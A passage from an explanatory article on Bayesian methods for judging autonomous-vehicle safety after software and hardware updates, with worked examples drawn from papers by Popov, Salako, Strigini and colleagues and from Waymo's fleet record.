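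|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0.75 | 0.05–2.34 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 1 incident in 5 million miles | 0.36 | 0.06–0.92 | 78% |
| 1 | 4 incidents in 20 million miles | 0.25 | 0.09–0.50 | 98% |

If the company's limit were 0.5 incidents per million miles, the new version would easily pass with the old data fully counted and fail without them.

The incident counts can't settle which factor is right, because a single incident in 2 million miles would be unsurprising whether the new version kept the old rate of 0.2 per million miles or was five times as dangerous. The chance of at least one incident is 33% at the old rate, and the chance of one or none is 41% at five times that rate.

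The choice matters less as the new version drives more. If the new version went on to have 25 incidents in 50 million miles, the estimate would be 0.51 if the old data were ignored and 0.42 if they were fully counted. But Waymo's whole fleet takes about 13 weeks to drive that far, and another release may well arrive first. Waymo's public comparison with human drivers pools all releases, which in effect uses a factor of 1.

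Engineers can get some idea of the right factor from what an update changes. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do, which made earlier encounters with stopped school buses a poor guide to later ones. The same release may have made little difference to how the cars passed parked vans. A company could therefore use a separate factor for each kind of situation. It should choose the factors before it sees the new results.

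### Popov's model of changing road conditions

Much of the research on these problems comes from the Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's, University of London, formerly City, University of London. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, divides driving into operating conditions, defined by such things as road type and weather, and gives each its own accident probability:

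accident probability per mile = sum of (share of miles in each condition × accident probability per mile in that condition)

Both the shares and the accident probabilities are uncertain. Popov uses a Dirichlet distribution for the shares, with one parameter per condition, and adds 1 to a condition's parameter for every mile driven in it. Each accident probability has a beta distribution with parameters α and β, which become α + r and β + N − r after r accidents in N miles.

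In Popov's example, five cars each drive 100 miles across five conditions without an accident. The numbers are invented, because Popov found no accident database in the United States, Britain or Germany with enough detail. The hardest condition starts with α = 2 and β = 299, an average of 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles, and the prior puts 10% of the driving there. Popov presents the results as curves, but the published parameters give these averages:

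| | Miles in the hardest condition | Accidents per 1,000 miles: prior | Using the car's own data | Using accident data from all five cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 7 of 100 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Car 3 | 45 of 100 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| All five cars | 127 of 500 | 2.3 | – | 2.5 |

Car 3's estimated risk rises after 100 miles without an accident because it spends far more of its time in the hardest condition than the prior assumed. Popov argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (2025) that a model with one overall rate would miss this increase. In such a model, miles without accidents can only lower the estimate.

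Sharing data reduces uncertainty faster because each car's estimate also draws on the miles other cars have driven in conditions it rarely encounters. In the hardest condition, Car 1's own 7 miles reduce the standard deviation of its accident probability by 2%, while the fleet's 127 miles reduce it by 30%. Each car's risk estimate still uses its own mix of roads, so two cars with the same software can have different estimated risks. Popov suggests that a manufacturer could also apply the fleet's accident probabilities to the expected mix of conditions in a new region.

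In a second version of the example, car 3 has two accidents, one in the hardest condition and one in another. Popov reports that the shared data still make both conditions look safer than the prior did. But the averages calculated from the published parameters rise, from 6.6 to 7.0 accidents per 1,000 miles in the hardest condition and from 2.5 to 3.2 in the other. With only car 3's data, they would rise to 8.7 and 3.6. Sharing data reduces the effect of the two accidents on the estimates, which is appropriate if they were bad luck but misleading if car 3 has a faulty sensor.

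The model assumes that all cars have the same accident probability in the same conditions and does not account for new releases. While an update is spreading through a fleet, an analyst would have to keep separate counts for the two versions or give the old version's counts less weight.

Popov also assumes that the accident probabilities for different conditions are independent, so an accident in one condition doesn't change the estimate for any other. But one software fault can cause accidents in several conditions. An appendix adds correlation between the conditions, and a correlation of 0.9 doubles the standard deviation of the overall accident probability. However, Popov adds the correlation after updating each condition separately, so an accident in the rain still wouldn't change the estimate for dry nights.

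A model with a shared cause would allow incidents in one driving condition to change the estimated rate in another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a release has a fault in detecting pedestrians, which raises the incident rate from 1 to 3 per million miles both in rain and on dry nights. The fleet then has two incidents in its first 500,000 rainy miles. That result is 3.3 times as likely with the fault as without it, so the probability of the fault rises to 27%. The expected rate on dry nights rises from 1.2 to 1.5 per million miles, even if the release has never driven on a dry night.

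Popov's example shows how the calculation works, but not how much a real fleet would gain. The example's prior implies an accident about every 440 miles. For a fleet with one accident per million miles, 500 miles of shared data would change almost nothing.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Specifying a complete prior means putting a probability on every possible accident rate, and few people could defend all those numbers. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs, and the result is the least favourable one that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

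Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, give an example about fatal crashes. An assessor is 90% confident that a car meets its engineering goal of at most one fatal event per 10 billion miles. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the limit, where a car that fails the requirement is hardest to distinguish from one that meets it. After m miles without a fatal event,

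confidence = θ × e^(−gm) ÷ (θ × e^(−gm) + (1 − θ) × e^(−pm))

where θ is the initial confidence (0.9), g is the goal and p is the limit. The confidence reaches 95% after 75.5 million miles.

The rule of three would require 300 million miles, and the reduction comes from the assessor's initial belief. An assessor who started with 50% confidence instead of 90% would need 297 million miles. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it does not test the beliefs the assessor states.

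*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another. An analyst who wants a cautious estimate of the expected number of deaths has to search for the worst prior for that estimate.

### "No worse than the old version"

After an update, a company may argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and so use the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can be too optimistic even if the new version is certainly no worse.

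Suppose the old version is equally likely to have a rate of 0.1 or 10 incidents per million miles. An update cuts the higher rate to 1 and leaves the lower rate unchanged. The new version then drives a million miles without an incident. A version with 10 incidents per million miles would almost never do that, so an analyst using the old distribution nearly rules out the higher rate and estimates 0.10 incidents per million miles. But the update has made the bad case harder to detect, because a version with 1 incident per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. The correct estimate is 0.36.

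The difference can also be large in less artificial cases. With one of the priors that Littlewood and colleagues use, an analyst who borrows the old distribution would estimate about 9 failures per million uses after 100,000 tests without a failure. If the analyst assumes only that the new version is no worse than the old one, the estimate could be as high as 26 per million.

How much can a good old record help, then? Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, prove a limit. Their assessor believes, with probability φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. As the old version's miles without a failure grow towards infinity, the worst-case confidence in the new version approaches

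φ × e^(−gm) ÷ (φ × e^(−gm) + (1 − φ) × e^(−pm))

where m now counts only the new version's miles, also without a failure. Before the new version has driven at all, m is zero and the expression equals φ. Even an endless perfect record therefore can't raise confidence in the new version above the judged probability that the update did no harm. With the goal and limit from the previous example and φ at 95%, reaching 99% confidence would take about 167 million new miles without a fatal event.

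The result depends on the words "whatever the old one's true failure rate". Suppose the assessor is only 95% confident overall that the new version is no worse. The remaining 5% of doubt could all lie in cases where the old version is extremely safe and the new one is not. A longer clean record for the old version makes those cases more likely. The formula that Salako and colleagues derive for this weaker belief gives the following results, if the assessor is also 90% confident that each version meets its goal and the new one has not yet driven:

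| Old version's miles without a fatal event | Worst-case confidence in the new version |
|---|---|
| A few | 89.5% |
| 460 million | 94.1% |
| 10 billion | 86% |
| 30 billion | 46% |

Past a certain point, more evidence that the old version is safe lowers confidence in the new one. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this unreasonable, but the weaker belief allows it, so the assessor has to look for evidence that supports the stronger belief.

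Some changes provide better evidence of improved safety than others. Repairing a known defect, or adding an independent monitor that can stop the car, should make the car safer no matter how safe it was before. Rewriting the software with better methods supports only the weaker belief, because a good method sometimes produces a bad program. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and a monitor tuned to the old software's mistakes may miss those of the new software.

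Salako and colleagues recommend basing φ on how often similar past changes have done harm, which requires a long record of such changes. If none of a company's last 20 comparable updates had made its cars less safe, it could claim with 95% confidence only that φ is at least 86%. It would also need to be sure that it would have noticed any harm.

Another gap in conservative Bayesian inference, which Popov criticises, is that it usually assumes one failure rate for all roads. Even the worst-case prior therefore gives no protection if the cars move to harder roads.

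*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a change of conditions. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving with the same software, and difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises the worst-case confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%.

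The paper equates those 1,000 winter scenarios with about 120 summer ones, a discount factor of 0.12. That seems too low for this case, because by the formula for a single system, the same rise in confidence would take about 550 summer scenarios, a factor of 0.55. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

### From Waymo's fifth to its sixth generation

Waymo's sixth-generation driving system has different sensors and computers from its fifth, so applying a single discount factor to the old record would be especially crude. It makes more sense to separate the record's evidence about the roads from its evidence about the equipment.

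Popov, Buerkle and colleagues make a similar separation in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022). They took the frequency and duration of hazards from more than 100 hours of drone recordings of German motorways, and perception errors from a different dataset. They consider safety arguments based on total mileage impractical when software changes often. With their approach, a company could keep its estimate of how often hazards occur and measure the new car's errors afresh.

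Suppose fifth-generation cars meet a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van 400 times per million miles. If the sixth-generation system then handles 600 such encounters without a late reaction, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on its rate of late reactions, or 2 per million miles on the same streets. Some of the 600 encounters could take place on a test track if they are as difficult as those on the road. The figure of 400 omits any pedestrians the old sensors missed, so even the estimate of how often these encounters happen depends partly on the old equipment.

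The same reasoning suggests how far other kinds of evidence should transfer:

| Fifth-generation evidence | Plausible use for the sixth generation | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How often cars meet roadworks, school buses and other hazards | High, for the same streets and seasons | New areas and hazards the old sensors missed |
| Tests of planning software with a correct list of objects | High, if the software and the car's braking and steering are similar | Planning with the new sensors' errors and delays |
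| Detection range and missed objects | Low | Labelled recordings from the new sensors, including fog, glare and rain |
| Failure rates of sensors and computers | Low, except for unchanged parts in similar positions | Laboratory tests and hours in service |

Shared software can also carry faults from one vehicle generation to the next. Waymo's recall for driving onto flooded roads covered both its fifth and sixth generations. Its construction-zone recall covered only the fifth, but that doesn't show that the sixth handles closures better, because the newer cars may have had little chance to encounter them on freeways.

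A company may be able to claim that some hardware changes do no harm, however good the old system was. Salako and colleagues give the example of replacing failure-prone parts with more reliable ones. But a completely new set of sensors could be better on average and still be worse in heavy spray, so the company would struggle to justify the stronger belief that the 2022 theorem requires.

Hardware failure rates also take a long time to measure. If 500 new cars each ran for 100 hours a week, showing that a part fails less than once per million hours would take 60 weeks without a failure. Those weeks would provide little evidence about wear in the fourth year. Older fifth-generation cars can provide that evidence only for parts they share with the new cars.

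A company can discount each kind of evidence separately only if it knows what caused each incident. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a related problem, in which a safety monitor's log records failures but not whether each one was needless braking or a missed danger. They find that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

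The earlier example shows how much the cause can matter. Suppose perception errors caused three of the old version's 4 incidents and a planning error caused the other, while the new version's single incident was a perception error. If the new version has new sensors but the same planning software, the analyst might ignore the old perception record and fully count the planning record. Splitting the prior's half-incident equally between the two causes gives

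(0.25 + 1) ÷ 2 + (0.25 + 1) ÷ 22 = 0.68 incidents per million miles

That is close to the 0.75 obtained by ignoring all the old data, even though the analyst has fully counted 20 million miles of planning experience. Most of the risk came from perception, where the old record no longer applies.

The missing evidence has to come from the new cars, which is a reason to introduce them gradually. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes extending a new system's operation in stages, using safe driving in each stage as evidence for the safety of the next.
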